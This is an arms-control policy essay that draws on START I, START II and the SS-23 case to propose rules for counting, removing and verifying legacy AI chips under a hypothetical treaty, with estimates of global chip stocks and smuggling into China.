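A register of old chips would start to go out of date as soon as inspectors finished it, because chips burn out, owners sell them, and companies move servers between countries. A treaty therefore needs rules for when an item joins the count, what removes it, and which state's total it belongs to. START I had detailed rules for adding and removing items. Its negotiators mostly avoided disputes over whose total an item belonged to by banning the arrangements that would have caused them.

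### Joining the count

Article III of the *START I Treaty* fixed a moment in the making of each weapon when it began to count:

| Item | Moment it started to count |
|---|---|
| Missile | When it first left the factory |
| Mobile launcher | When it first left the factory |
| Silo | When builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first |
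| Submarine launch tube | When the shipyard launched the submarine |
| Heavy bomber | When the airframe first came out of the assembly building |

Most of these moments come well before the weapon is ready for use. An American submarine with 24 tubes for the Trident II would have added 192 warheads to the total on the day it entered the water, although the navy might not have loaded a missile for months. Most of these moments also involve something outdoors that a satellite can see. The 12-month rule prevented a builder from keeping a silo almost finished indefinitely.

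Conversions that raised a bomber's count took effect sooner than those that lowered it. If a side fitted an ordinary nuclear bomber with long-range cruise missiles, the higher count applied as soon as the aircraft left the workshop. If a side removed that equipment, the aircraft kept its old count while it stood at a viewing site, where the other side had 20 days to inspect it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, another commentary by American officials, explains that upward conversions needed no inspection because there was "no cheating scenario that makes sense". A side would gain nothing by pretending that its bombers were more dangerous than they were.

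### Leaving it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* gives the rules for removing items from the count and specifies where workers had to cut them. To eliminate a mobile missile, the owner gave 30 days' notice. Inspectors confirmed the type, read the missile's unique identifier, and watched workers burn or blow up any fuel left in the stages and crush or cut the motor cases. The owner could keep the guidance electronics and the warheads.

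A silo counted until workers had dug it out to a depth of eight metres or blown it up to a depth of six, and the hole then had to stay open for 90 days so that satellites could see it. A bomber stopped counting as soon as workers cut off its tail at a place that was obviously not a joint, and they then had 60 days to finish destroying it. According to the American commentary, the deadline was meant to keep either side from building up a large group of aircraft that no longer counted but had not been destroyed.

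One clause in START I responded to a problem under the INF Treaty of 1987, which had required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet workers cut up the launch vehicles of one such missile, the SS-23, then welded sections back on to some of them. START I let owners reuse launch vehicles, as Moscow wanted, but required workers to cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of each chassis and prohibited anyone from lengthening it again.

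Under the protocol, an owner that judged it had lost a weapon in an accident notified the other side of the place, the date and any known circumstances. The weapon stopped counting from that date, and the protocol provided for no inspection. If the owner judged that a weapon was damaged beyond repair, it still had to destroy the weapon by the usual procedure, with inspection, before the count fell. The looser rule for lost weapons was tolerable because strategic weapons are few and their accidents are hard to miss, so a government could not plausibly claim to have lost many of them.

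Owners could also take weapons off the count by making them unusable and displaying them in museums. Each side could display up to 20 missiles, 20 launchers and 20 bombers this way, in addition to those already on display when the treaty was signed, which it only had to list. Russian inspectors once asked about a Poseidon submarine missile at the Washington Navy Yard museum that was missing from the American list. The US State Department's *Supplemental Documents* (2002) records the reply that the missile was an inert mock-up, on display since 1980, and that the United States had left it off by mistake.

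### Conversions that could not be undone

START I barred both sides from turning a non-nuclear bomber into a nuclear one, a training bomber into any other kind, or a former heavy bomber back into a heavy bomber. They also could not re-equip a bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles after removing them. Without these bans, either side could have lowered its count in peacetime while keeping the aircraft ready to return to their old role in a crisis.

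START II would have relaxed this. Under Article IV, in NTI's *START II Treaty*, each side could have moved up to 100 bombers to a conventional role without altering their weapons equipment. Only bombers that had never counted as cruise-missile carriers would have been eligible. The American rationale, published by the Federation of American Scientists, was to have bombers available for conventional wars around the world. START I's rules on separate bases and distance from nuclear stores would have applied to these bombers, and their crews could not have trained for nuclear missions. The bombers would also have needed a difference from nuclear bombers that satellites and inspectors could see.

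The owner could return any bomber in the conventional role to a nuclear role after 90 days' notice, but could never make it conventional again. A returned bomber had to look different both from bombers still in the conventional role and from those that had never left the nuclear one, so that inspectors could tell which had been returned.

START II capped each side at 3,500 warheads and counted each bomber at the number of weapons it was actually equipped to carry. If the United States had moved its 95 B-1s to the conventional role, at 16 weapons each, it would have taken 1,520 warheads off its total without scrapping an aircraft. The bombers would have counted again once they returned to the nuclear role, so the right to return them did not let a side legally exceed the cap. But a state about to leave the treaty would still have had the bombers available for nuclear use.

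This was never tested. NTI's *START II* reports that the Senate approved the treaty in 1996 and the Russian parliament approved it in 2000, with conditions that the United States never met. Russia withdrew in June 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Russian opponents had complained that the terms let the United States go on "reducing without destroying", chiefly because it could take warheads off its submarine missiles and store them. The complaint was fair, and it applies to any rule that credits an owner for a change it can reverse.

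### Weapons in other countries

START I banned both sides from basing strategic weapons outside their own territory. Bombers could still be stationed abroad temporarily, but a side had to tell the other if any stayed longer than 30 days, and within 48 hours if more than 30 were abroad at once. The treaty gave inspectors no right to enter a third country, though the two governments might agree to a visit if a dispute arose. The ban therefore kept nearly all the weapons on their owner's territory, where inspectors could go.

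The two sides also promised not to transfer strategic weapons to third states. The treaty's Agreed Statements, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, exempt "patterns of cooperation" that already existed at signature. Both governments acknowledged that only one existed, the American sale of Trident missiles to Britain. The United States insisted that START did not apply to Britain's forces, so British Tridents counted toward neither side's total, even though the Americans would store Britain's spare missiles in Georgia. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American commentary records that the chief Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied, which was reasonable because the exemption covered only one, openly acknowledged customer.

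The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, which left its missiles in four countries. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, which counted as 1,040 warheads, and Ukraine had 176 land-based missiles, which counted as 1,240. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine jointly took over the Soviet obligations and agreed to arrange among themselves how to meet the limits. They shared one ceiling of 6,000 warheads. The US State Department's *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* shows that any of the four could authorise another to represent it at a session of the treaty's commission. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to give up nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1996 all their warheads had gone to Russia.

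START II banned Russia and the United States from transferring heavy missiles such as the SS-18 to anyone, including the other START parties. The ban applied from the day they signed, so Russia could not have met its lower limit by handing SS-18s to Kazakhstan.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty produced the worst case of weapons that counted against no one's total. *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (Arms Control Association, 1997) reports that the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23s to its allies two years before signing, 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Those figures later became settled. None of the three countries was a party to the treaty.

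The United States learned this late. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, wrote in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that Soviet officials declared 200 SS-23s when they signed the treaty in December 1987 and 239 when it took effect. American inspectors monitored the destruction of 239, and in October 1989 Moscow announced that it had finished destroying them (Los Angeles Times, 1990). On 23 February 1990 the Bush administration told Congress that the treaty was meeting its goal (Los Angeles Times, April 1990).

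Within days, an article in the East German press disclosed that the country had SS-23s. At about the same time, American military observers driving through East Germany photographed what they took to be a battalion of the missiles with East German markings (Roanoke Times, *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact*, 1990). It isn't clear from the press reports which came first. On 7 March East Germany acknowledged having 24 of the missiles (Los Angeles Times, 1990). By the end of the month, Soviet officials had named all three recipients in reply to American questions (Roanoke Times, 1990).

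Hyde wrote that American intelligence had "no inkling" of the missiles. He had a motive to make the failure look bad, because he was using the case to argue that START would be impossible to verify, but the administration's reassurance to Congress in February supports him on this point. Six months after the disclosure, the only official figures he could cite still ranged from under 50 missiles to perhaps 100. If 72 is right, the declaration covered 239 of 311 missiles and left out 23 per cent.

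Hyde conceded that the Soviet Union had probably not broken the treaty if it made the transfers before signing, but he complained that the Senate had approved the treaty without knowing about them. Some American officials were inclined to think that the missiles had simply got "lost". The United States had also kept West Germany's Pershing 1A missiles out of the treaty, but everyone knew about those and West Germany had promised to scrap them. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a scholarly chapter, the allies on both sides gave up their missiles by their own decision between 1991 and 2002.

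### Putting chips on the list and taking them off

START I began counting items when they left the factory, which does not work for chips that left years ago. The parties would also need a counting date, because the legacy tier's registration deadline does not settle which chips an owner has to register. Every A100, H100 and H20 that a state's companies and agencies held on that date would count, whether it was in a server, a repair shop, a warehouse or a lorry at the border. The SS-23s are a reason to set the date well before signature, because a state that expects a treaty could otherwise transfer chips to a friendly neighbour and then submit a truthful register. Each party should also list the old chips it moved abroad in the two years before signing and name the recipients.

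START I raised counts quickly and lowered them slowly, an approach that would suit chips well. An H20 would count as an H100 from the day its owner unlocked it. An H100 fitted with a secure enclosure would leave the tier only after an inspector had seen the work. If the owner later opened the enclosure, the chip would immediately return to the tier and, as with START II's bombers, could not leave again unless it was scrapped. Without this limit, owners could move chips in and out of the tier depending on which inspections were due.

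START II's discount for bombers in a conventional role is a poor model for chips that an owner has switched off and stored. Returning a bomber to a nuclear role required 90 days' notice and a change of base, whereas a stored server can be returned to use by plugging it in. Stored chips should therefore keep counting in full.

Destruction should target the parts a workshop cannot rebuild: the die and the memory beside it. The memory must be destroyed because a skilled workshop might be able to move working stacks to another accelerator. The owner could keep the circuit board, heat sink and power components.

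Inspectors also have to know that a chip being destroyed is on the list. A dead chip cannot produce a cryptographic signature to prove its identity, and serial numbers are easy to alter. Inspectors could adapt START I's use of unique identifiers for mobile missiles by fixing a tamper-evident tag to each chip when they first count it. They would later accept the chip for destruction only if the tag was intact. Without tags, a state could buy scrapped H100s abroad and hand them in instead of its registered ones, which would keep running.

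### Fifty thousand dead chips

If the state with a million chips reports that 5 per cent of each type failed in the first year, it removes 15,000 A100s, 25,000 H100s and 10,000 H20s, and its count falls by about 31,200 H100-equivalents. The other side checks only the reports. It confirms that every serial number is on the register, that none appears twice, and that each report gives a believable cause. False reports could pass these checks as easily as true ones. Attestation does not help even while the keys are sound, because it can show that a chip is working but not that it has failed.

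The failure rate would not expose the cheat either. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs or GPU memory had caused 220 interruptions in a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. That is an annual rate of about 9 per cent, but many of those chips probably returned to service after a reset or a repair. Reuters reported in July 2025 that workshops in China were repairing NVIDIA's AI chips, one of them up to 500 a month. The share of chips that fail permanently could be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, and only the owner would know which.

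| What lies behind the 50,000 reports | H100-equivalents hidden after one year |
|---|---|
| All the chips are dead | 0 |
| 20,000 are dead; the 30,000 working ones are spread evenly across types | About 18,700 |
| 20,000 are dead; the 30,000 working ones are all H100s | 30,000 |
| None is dead, and all are H100s | 50,000 |

The gap grows with time. If 2 per cent of the chips failed each year and the state reported 5 per cent, about 108,000 working chips would be off the register after four years. If they were spread evenly across types, they would be worth about 67,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of the original fleet. Since old chips count inside the main limit, the state could also buy new chips to replace the working ones it had reported as failed, and keep both.

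START I's rule for disabled weapons would stop most of this. A chip would stay on the list until inspectors had seen its remains, so the owner would have to give up a tagged chip for every false report. Fifty thousand chips a year is 200 every working day, which a team at one or two destruction sites could manage. An honest owner would only have to keep its failed chips in a locked room until the next visit.

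The arms-control rule for accidental loss should not apply to chips, because a chip is small enough to lose without anyone noticing. Missing chips should still count, except for a small yearly allowance of perhaps 500 for theft and shipwreck. Chips destroyed in a data hall fire need no allowance, because their remains can be counted.

### Owner, host or user

The difference between an item's owner and its host matters much more for chips than it did for weapons under START I. In November 2025 Microsoft said that it had built up computing power in the United Arab Emirates equal to 21,500 A100s, using A100s, H100s and H200s exported under American licences. By TPP that is about 6,800 H100-equivalents. The chips are in the Emirates but belong to an American company, which uses them to give its customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

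| State charged | Result for Microsoft's chips in the Emirates | What the verifier would need | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | All count for the United States | Company records | Sell the chips to a foreign company and rent them back |
| The host | All count for the Emirates | Access to the data halls | Put the chips in a state outside the treaty |
| The remote user's | Divided among the customers' countries | The provider's records of who used what | Rent through a foreign intermediary |

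Counting chips against the user's total comes closest to addressing the concern behind a treaty, which is who gets to train and run powerful models. But customers change by the hour, and no cloud company would willingly show its customer records to a foreign inspectorate. Counting them against the host's total is the most practical choice when the host has joined the treaty, since only the host can let inspectors in. If the Emirates had not joined, however, Microsoft's chips there would be left out of every total, as the SS-23s were.

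A ban on placing chips abroad would solve this, as START I did, but Microsoft would have to ship its servers home. A simpler rule would count chips toward the host's total if the host is a party and toward the total of the owner's state if it is not. Microsoft's 6,800 H100-equivalents would then count toward the United States' total until the Emirates joined. To prevent another SS-23 case, a used chip that a party sends to a state outside the treaty after the counting date would stay in the sender's total until that state joins or inspectors see the chip destroyed.

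Renting would still be a gap. Chinese companies have reportedly rented NVIDIA chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and under this rule none of those chips would count toward China's total. A modest remedy, modeled on START I's notices about bombers abroad, could require each party to report any customer that rents more than, say, 1,000 old chips for longer than 30 days. A lease that gives one customer a whole cluster for a year is hard to distinguish from ownership, and the parties would do better to count those chips toward the total of the customer's state.

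Allies whose companies run data centres in one another's countries might prefer a shared ceiling, like the one the four Soviet successor states had. Chips could then move between them without changing the total. The allies would have to agree in advance on who would make cuts if their total exceeded the ceiling, because the other side could not decide that for them.

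## Declared inventories that could not be checked

START I's rules on bases, transfers and destruction applied only to weapons that both sides had agreed to count. They never agreed to count nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, or the Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. Instead, the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged written declarations about these weapons on 31 July 1991, the day George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty.

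The declarations were politically binding, meaning that neither government could enforce the other's promise under international law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, another commentary by American officials, explains that no rules govern how a state changes or abandons such a promise. A state that broke one would face "an appropriate political response". The arrangement also suited the American government, because the law barred it from limiting its armaments except through a treaty or an act of Congress, and this rule did not apply to promises without legal force. The Senate received the declarations for information only.

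### Cruise missiles at sea

Each side promised to declare every year the largest number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles it planned to deploy in each of the following five years. It could raise or lower these figures annually, but no year's figure could exceed 880. The limit covered only missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres that were aboard ships and submarines, so either navy could keep any number ashore.

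The two sides also agreed to exchange confidential lists of the ship and submarine classes that could carry these missiles. Both renounced cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead, which neither side had.

The two sides also disagreed over shorter-range missiles, which the United States wanted to include because they could threaten its coast. The Soviet Union, the only side with such missiles that were nuclear, wanted to exclude those with ranges below 600 kilometres and cited SALT II's protocol as a precedent. They settled on a confidential yearly figure for missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres, and these missiles did not count toward the 880.

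Soviet negotiators had spent most of the talks trying to bring sea-launched cruise missiles into the treaty itself. The United States refused, partly because it did not consider them strategic weapons and partly because it thought limits on them were "inherently unverifiable". The American missile, the Tomahawk, is about six metres long and fits in a torpedo tube. Its nuclear and conventional versions look the same from outside, and satellites cannot see into a launch tube or a warehouse. The US Navy also refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so it did not want Soviet inspectors aboard.

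In July 1989 American scientists placed a radiation detector on a launch tube of the Soviet cruiser Slava, in the Black Sea, and detected the warhead inside. "Inherently" was therefore too strong a word, since an inspector on deck could have told a nuclear missile from a conventional one. But no detector could have found missiles in an undeclared warehouse, and a navy could have loaded them onto ships within days.

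The limit of 880 constrained very little. The US Navy had planned to buy at most 758 nuclear Tomahawks, and the American commentary acknowledges that the limit was larger than any inventory the United States had or intended to have. The Soviet Union got a nominal ceiling and a promise to keep looking for acceptable ways to verify one. American officials wrote soon afterwards that nobody had found any, and that the two governments were not discussing the matter.

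### The Backfire

The United States had wanted to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, while the Soviet Union maintained, as it had during SALT II, that the Backfire was a medium bomber and should be left out of the treaty. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev had assured Jimmy Carter that Soviet factories would build no more than 30 a year. In 1991 the two sides again excluded the bomber, in return for a Soviet promise not to give it intercontinental range by any means, including in-flight refuelling, and to keep no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. The Soviet Union could not shift part of one service's allowance to the other.

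The United States could count Backfires on their airfields by satellite, so this promise was much easier to check than the one on cruise missiles. The Soviet Union kept the number out of the treaty because including it would have conceded the American claim that the Backfire was a strategic weapon. The ceilings were also generous, since Soviet and Russian factories built only about 500 Backfires before production ended in 1993.

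The agreement on the Tu-95RTs, a Soviet naval reconnaissance aircraft, shows what an owner could offer when it was willing to be checked. START I left all 37 of these aircraft out of its count. In letters reproduced in the US State Department's *START Treaty Associated Documents*, the Soviet government described the features that distinguished them from bombers, such as the lack of a bomb bay. It promised to supply photographs and exhibit one aircraft, gave the Americans the right to ask to see the other 36 at two airfields, and agreed not to base the aircraft with heavy bombers. Both governments accepted these terms in a formal agreement for as long as the treaty lasted.

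### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after the exchange, Bush made a unilateral promise to remove all tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear Tomahawks, from American surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises in early October. American officials expected the numbers in both sides' yearly cruise-missile declarations to fall to zero as a result, although the United States would still submit its declarations.

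The two leaders also promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992. Neither side gave the other an inventory to start from or allowed inspectors to watch the work. The weapons came off the ships quickly, but outsiders had much less evidence about what happened to the warheads in storage.

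In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments under the 1991 initiatives. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these were goodwill initiatives, not obligations. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 listed them among the commitments that Russia was violating. Comparing numbers could not settle these accusations, because there was no agreed starting number. American policy also changed. The United States kept its nuclear Tomahawks in storage until the early 2010s, and the 2018 review called for a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, which Congress has since told the Pentagon to develop.

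### When a promise was enough

The United States could accept a Soviet declaration on cruise missiles that it could not check, because a false one would have done it little harm. The declared missiles did not count toward START I's limit of 6,000 warheads, so hiding some would not have distorted that count. The ceiling on cruise missiles was higher than the number the United States planned to deploy, and it would make its own declaration only if the Soviet Union did the same. The declarations were also not legally binding, which made it easier to accept a limit that neither side could verify.

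Critics argue that unverifiable limits are worse than none. A government with a free press and a watchful legislature will find it hard to cheat, so the limit constrains it more than it constrains a secretive rival. That government may also cut its own forces or stop looking for violations because it trusts the agreement. The critics' best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme for the next two decades, which Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

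The example is less damaging than it looks because the United States decided to give up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and not in return for the Soviet signature. A written promise also gives intelligence agencies something specific to disprove, and a government that has lied in writing suffers more political damage than one that said nothing. The critics have the better case when a limit requires a state to give up something valuable and its rival could gain by hiding some of the same thing.

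Old AI chips fall into that group, because every chip an owner left out of its declaration would make room under the main limit for a newer one. A promise modeled on the cruise-missile declaration would not be enough for a legacy tier. The first declaration of chips should be legally binding, and the parties should treat its totals as provisional until inspectors have counted the halls.

### The first declaration of old chips

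The first declaration would need an exact moment on the counting date, such as midnight in Geneva, and a chip in transit at that moment would belong to the sender. Each entry should be something that a record outside the owner's control might contradict:

| Entry | What the owner states | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Type, serial number and, for an H100 or H20, its public key | Maker's sales records |
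| Origin | Seller, purchase date and country of dispatch | Customs records |
| Site | Address, floor plan and number of servers | Satellite images and site visits |
| Power | Maximum load of each hall | Grid connections and cooling equipment |
| Condition | Working, stored or awaiting repair | Site visits |
| Transfers | Old chips sent abroad in the previous two years, with recipients | Recipient's import records |
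| Forecast | Chips the owner expects to scrap in each of the next five years | Later destruction records |

The idea of including a forecast comes from the cruise-missile declaration. If actual scrapping differed greatly from the plan, the other side would have reason to ask questions, although the difference alone would prove nothing.

In START I's database, the United States also had to enter "NONE" for any category of base it did not have, such as one for missiles on road vehicles. A chip declaration should likewise require a number or "none" for every type on the closed list. A state that left out its H20s would then have made a false statement and could not claim to have forgotten them. START I also required a party to report a new facility within five days of its becoming subject to the treaty and to include it in the next six-monthly update. The same timetable would suit a new data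 hall for old chips.

Some states will not want to hand over a million serial numbers, which could reveal their suppliers and the layout of their clusters. An owner could instead give the other side a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code computed from the entry and a random number, without revealing the entry. If the owner later shows an inspector the entry and its random number, the inspector can recompute the code, which will differ if the entry has changed. Most of the list could therefore stay secret, but the owner could not alter an entry after filing and still pass this check. A quantum computer that could forge an H100's signature would not break this method, because the hashes do not depend on the same mathematics.

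The harder obstacle is that a truthful declaration may expose a crime. If China listed the serial numbers of H100s that reached it in violation of American export controls, American prosecutors could trace the sellers, so Chinese buyers would have a strong reason to leave those chips out. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the declaration in export-control cases, at least for chips that arrived before the counting date. Congress would dislike this concession, but without it the declaration would omit the chips that are hardest to find by other means.

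### Paying for late corrections

Honest owners will make mistakes. A ministry may not know what its universities bought in 2021, and a company may find a forgotten crate. For the first 60 days, say, a state should be able to correct its declaration without penalty. After that, it should have to scrap any chip it adds, or an equal amount of registered capacity. Even an honest declaration would not have let the owner keep the added chips without limit, since the ceiling would already have been set from the corrected total.

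If the other side finds the chips first, the cost has to be much higher. Suppose an owner hides chips worth N H100-equivalents, and the chance that somebody finds them is p. When that happens, the owner gives up the hidden chips and must scrap m times as much registered capacity. It can expect to gain (1 − p) × N from hiding and to lose p × m × N. Hiding stops paying when

m > (1 − p) ÷ p.

No such treaty exists, so p is unknown, but work on smuggling offers a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken into China, assumes that outsiders have detected about 25 per cent of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The multiplier m would have to exceed 3 if p were 25 per cent, 9 if it were 10 per cent, and 0.25 if it were 80 per cent.

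With a penalty multiplier of three, a state caught hiding 50,000 H100-equivalents would lose them and have to scrap another 150,000, about a quarter of the fleet in the running example. A state facing a much larger penalty might leave the treaty, so penalties cannot make up for very poor detection.

### Records that could contradict a false declaration

Makers' sales records are the best check on chips that companies sold legally. Outsiders can also estimate many of these sales from public information. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's published revenue among its chip types using their prices and the company's comments to investors. It estimates that China imported roughly 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion and equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. If China declared only 200,000 H20s, analysts would know the figure was wrong without inspecting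 any buildings. Nvidia's invoices would give a more precise count.

A sales record becomes less useful once the buyer moves or resells the chip. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 may have been in storage or awaiting installation, so the gap does not prove smuggling, and American authorities are still investigating. But the case shows that comparing purchases with an inventory can reveal a discrepancy worth investigating.

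Relying on makers' records would favour the United States, where most makers are based, because Chinese officials would have to trust American companies' books. American officials would have the same problem with Huawei, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* identifies as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. A workable treaty would have to require makers in both countries to open their records for the listed types.

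Customs data can be checked without the owner's help, because both the exporting and importing countries should record each shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at around $31,000 each. Epoch AI treats the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but there are other possible explanations. The two countries may attribute goods in transit differently, and the server categories include other hardware besides AI servers. China also recorded the imports openly, since selling these chips is legal there. A state that expected a treaty to use its customs data could publish less of it.

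Electricity use can show the minimum amount of equipment in a hall, but not the maximum, because chips may be idle. If a hall draws more power than its declared chips and their cooling could use, it must contain other equipment. A ChinaTalk analyst who estimated China's computing power from its likely workloads assumed that only 20 per cent of the fleet was running at any moment. Power readings are also poor at detecting chips spread across many sites. Fifty thousand hidden H100s would draw 35 megawatts at full load, not counting the rest of the servers. That would be conspicuous in one building, but spread over a hundred buildings it would be 0.35 megawatts in each, no more than an ordinary factory uses.

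Intelligence agencies could add intercepted messages, photographs and informants' reports, but their failure to notice the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe is a reason not to rely on these sources alone. AI models may provide a newer kind of evidence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories bear traces of Blackwell chips. China cannot legally buy those chips, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them. The traces do not show which, but a count of chips on a state's territory would include smuggled chips and exclude those rented abroad.

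Whistleblowers know things that satellites cannot see, such as which crates were secretly removed. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information produces and protect them from retaliation. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that credible tips would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

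Such rewards might work for a salesman in Singapore, but they would do much less for an engineer at a secret Chinese data centre, who would risk prison and could not easily collect the money. A treaty could at least forbid states from punishing people who report to its inspectorate, although the states committing the worst violations would be the least likely to comply.

These checks all work best on large, recent and commercial movements of chips, so the declaration would be most trustworthy for the H100s and H20s that large companies bought directly, and least trustworthy for second-hand A100s.

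### How many chips there are

Current estimates show how much uncertainty a declaration would have to resolve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power, of which about 16 million were in operation. The second figure assumes a three-month lag between sale and use, and a longer lag would lower it.

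The total has risen quickly since. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In summer 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cited Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. The chip count is more useful for planning a register, which lists physical chips, although many of those chips would be too new for a legacy tier.

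The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. Absolute figures for China are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives two estimates. One, based on shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented capacity, is 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and the other, based on workloads, is 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their results until both had finished.

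That agreement is partly luck. The workload estimate divides a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents by the share of the fleet in use. The analyst chose 20 per cent, which gives 2.8 million, but considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. In November ChinaTalk used a new model to estimate that chips rented abroad, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, made up a fifth of China's supply. That implies a total of about six million, but because the model changed, it is hard to say how much of the increase is real.

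A declaration would most need to include smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged that smuggling was already large enough to undermine American export controls. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Based on the stock that sellers claimed, it estimated that about 100,000 H100s might have been on sale in December 2024, but warned that the data were probably unreliable.

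Epoch AI approached the quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it gathered the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted them for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each and added chips that bypass the open market, which gave 700,000. It then blended the results. The table compares its figures with two earlier estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent ranges:

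| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Took CNAS's figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for the Chinese side. They differ mostly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks newer Blackwell chips made up about half of the 2025 total, which raises the computing power faster than the number of chips.

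Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about twice the whole fleet in the running example. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, these estimates could neither confirm nor refute the declaration. A declaration of 50,000 would be easier to dispute, because it would fall well below the low end of the range and below the quantities in the cases already alleged.

### Laws on registering and locating chips

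Better records would narrow these ranges, and the United States is moving toward collecting some of them. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require chipmakers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules.

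The committee's text counted periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as a sufficient security mechanism. Laiba Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could remove incriminating equipment before an audit they expected. The text also gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the bill was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. The same week Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for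 American government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

A Commerce Department rule took effect sooner, on 19 November. As ChinaTalk explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports their shipments monthly, and those reports could be a useful source for a register. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required notice before anyone exports or tranships American AI chips.

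These measures apply mainly to new exports or later transfers, so they will not produce a register of old chips. An A100 that has sat in the same rack since 2021 may never be covered. The measures also serve American export controls, which makes Beijing suspicious of them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features, after American lawmakers had called for such features. Nvidia denied that it did.

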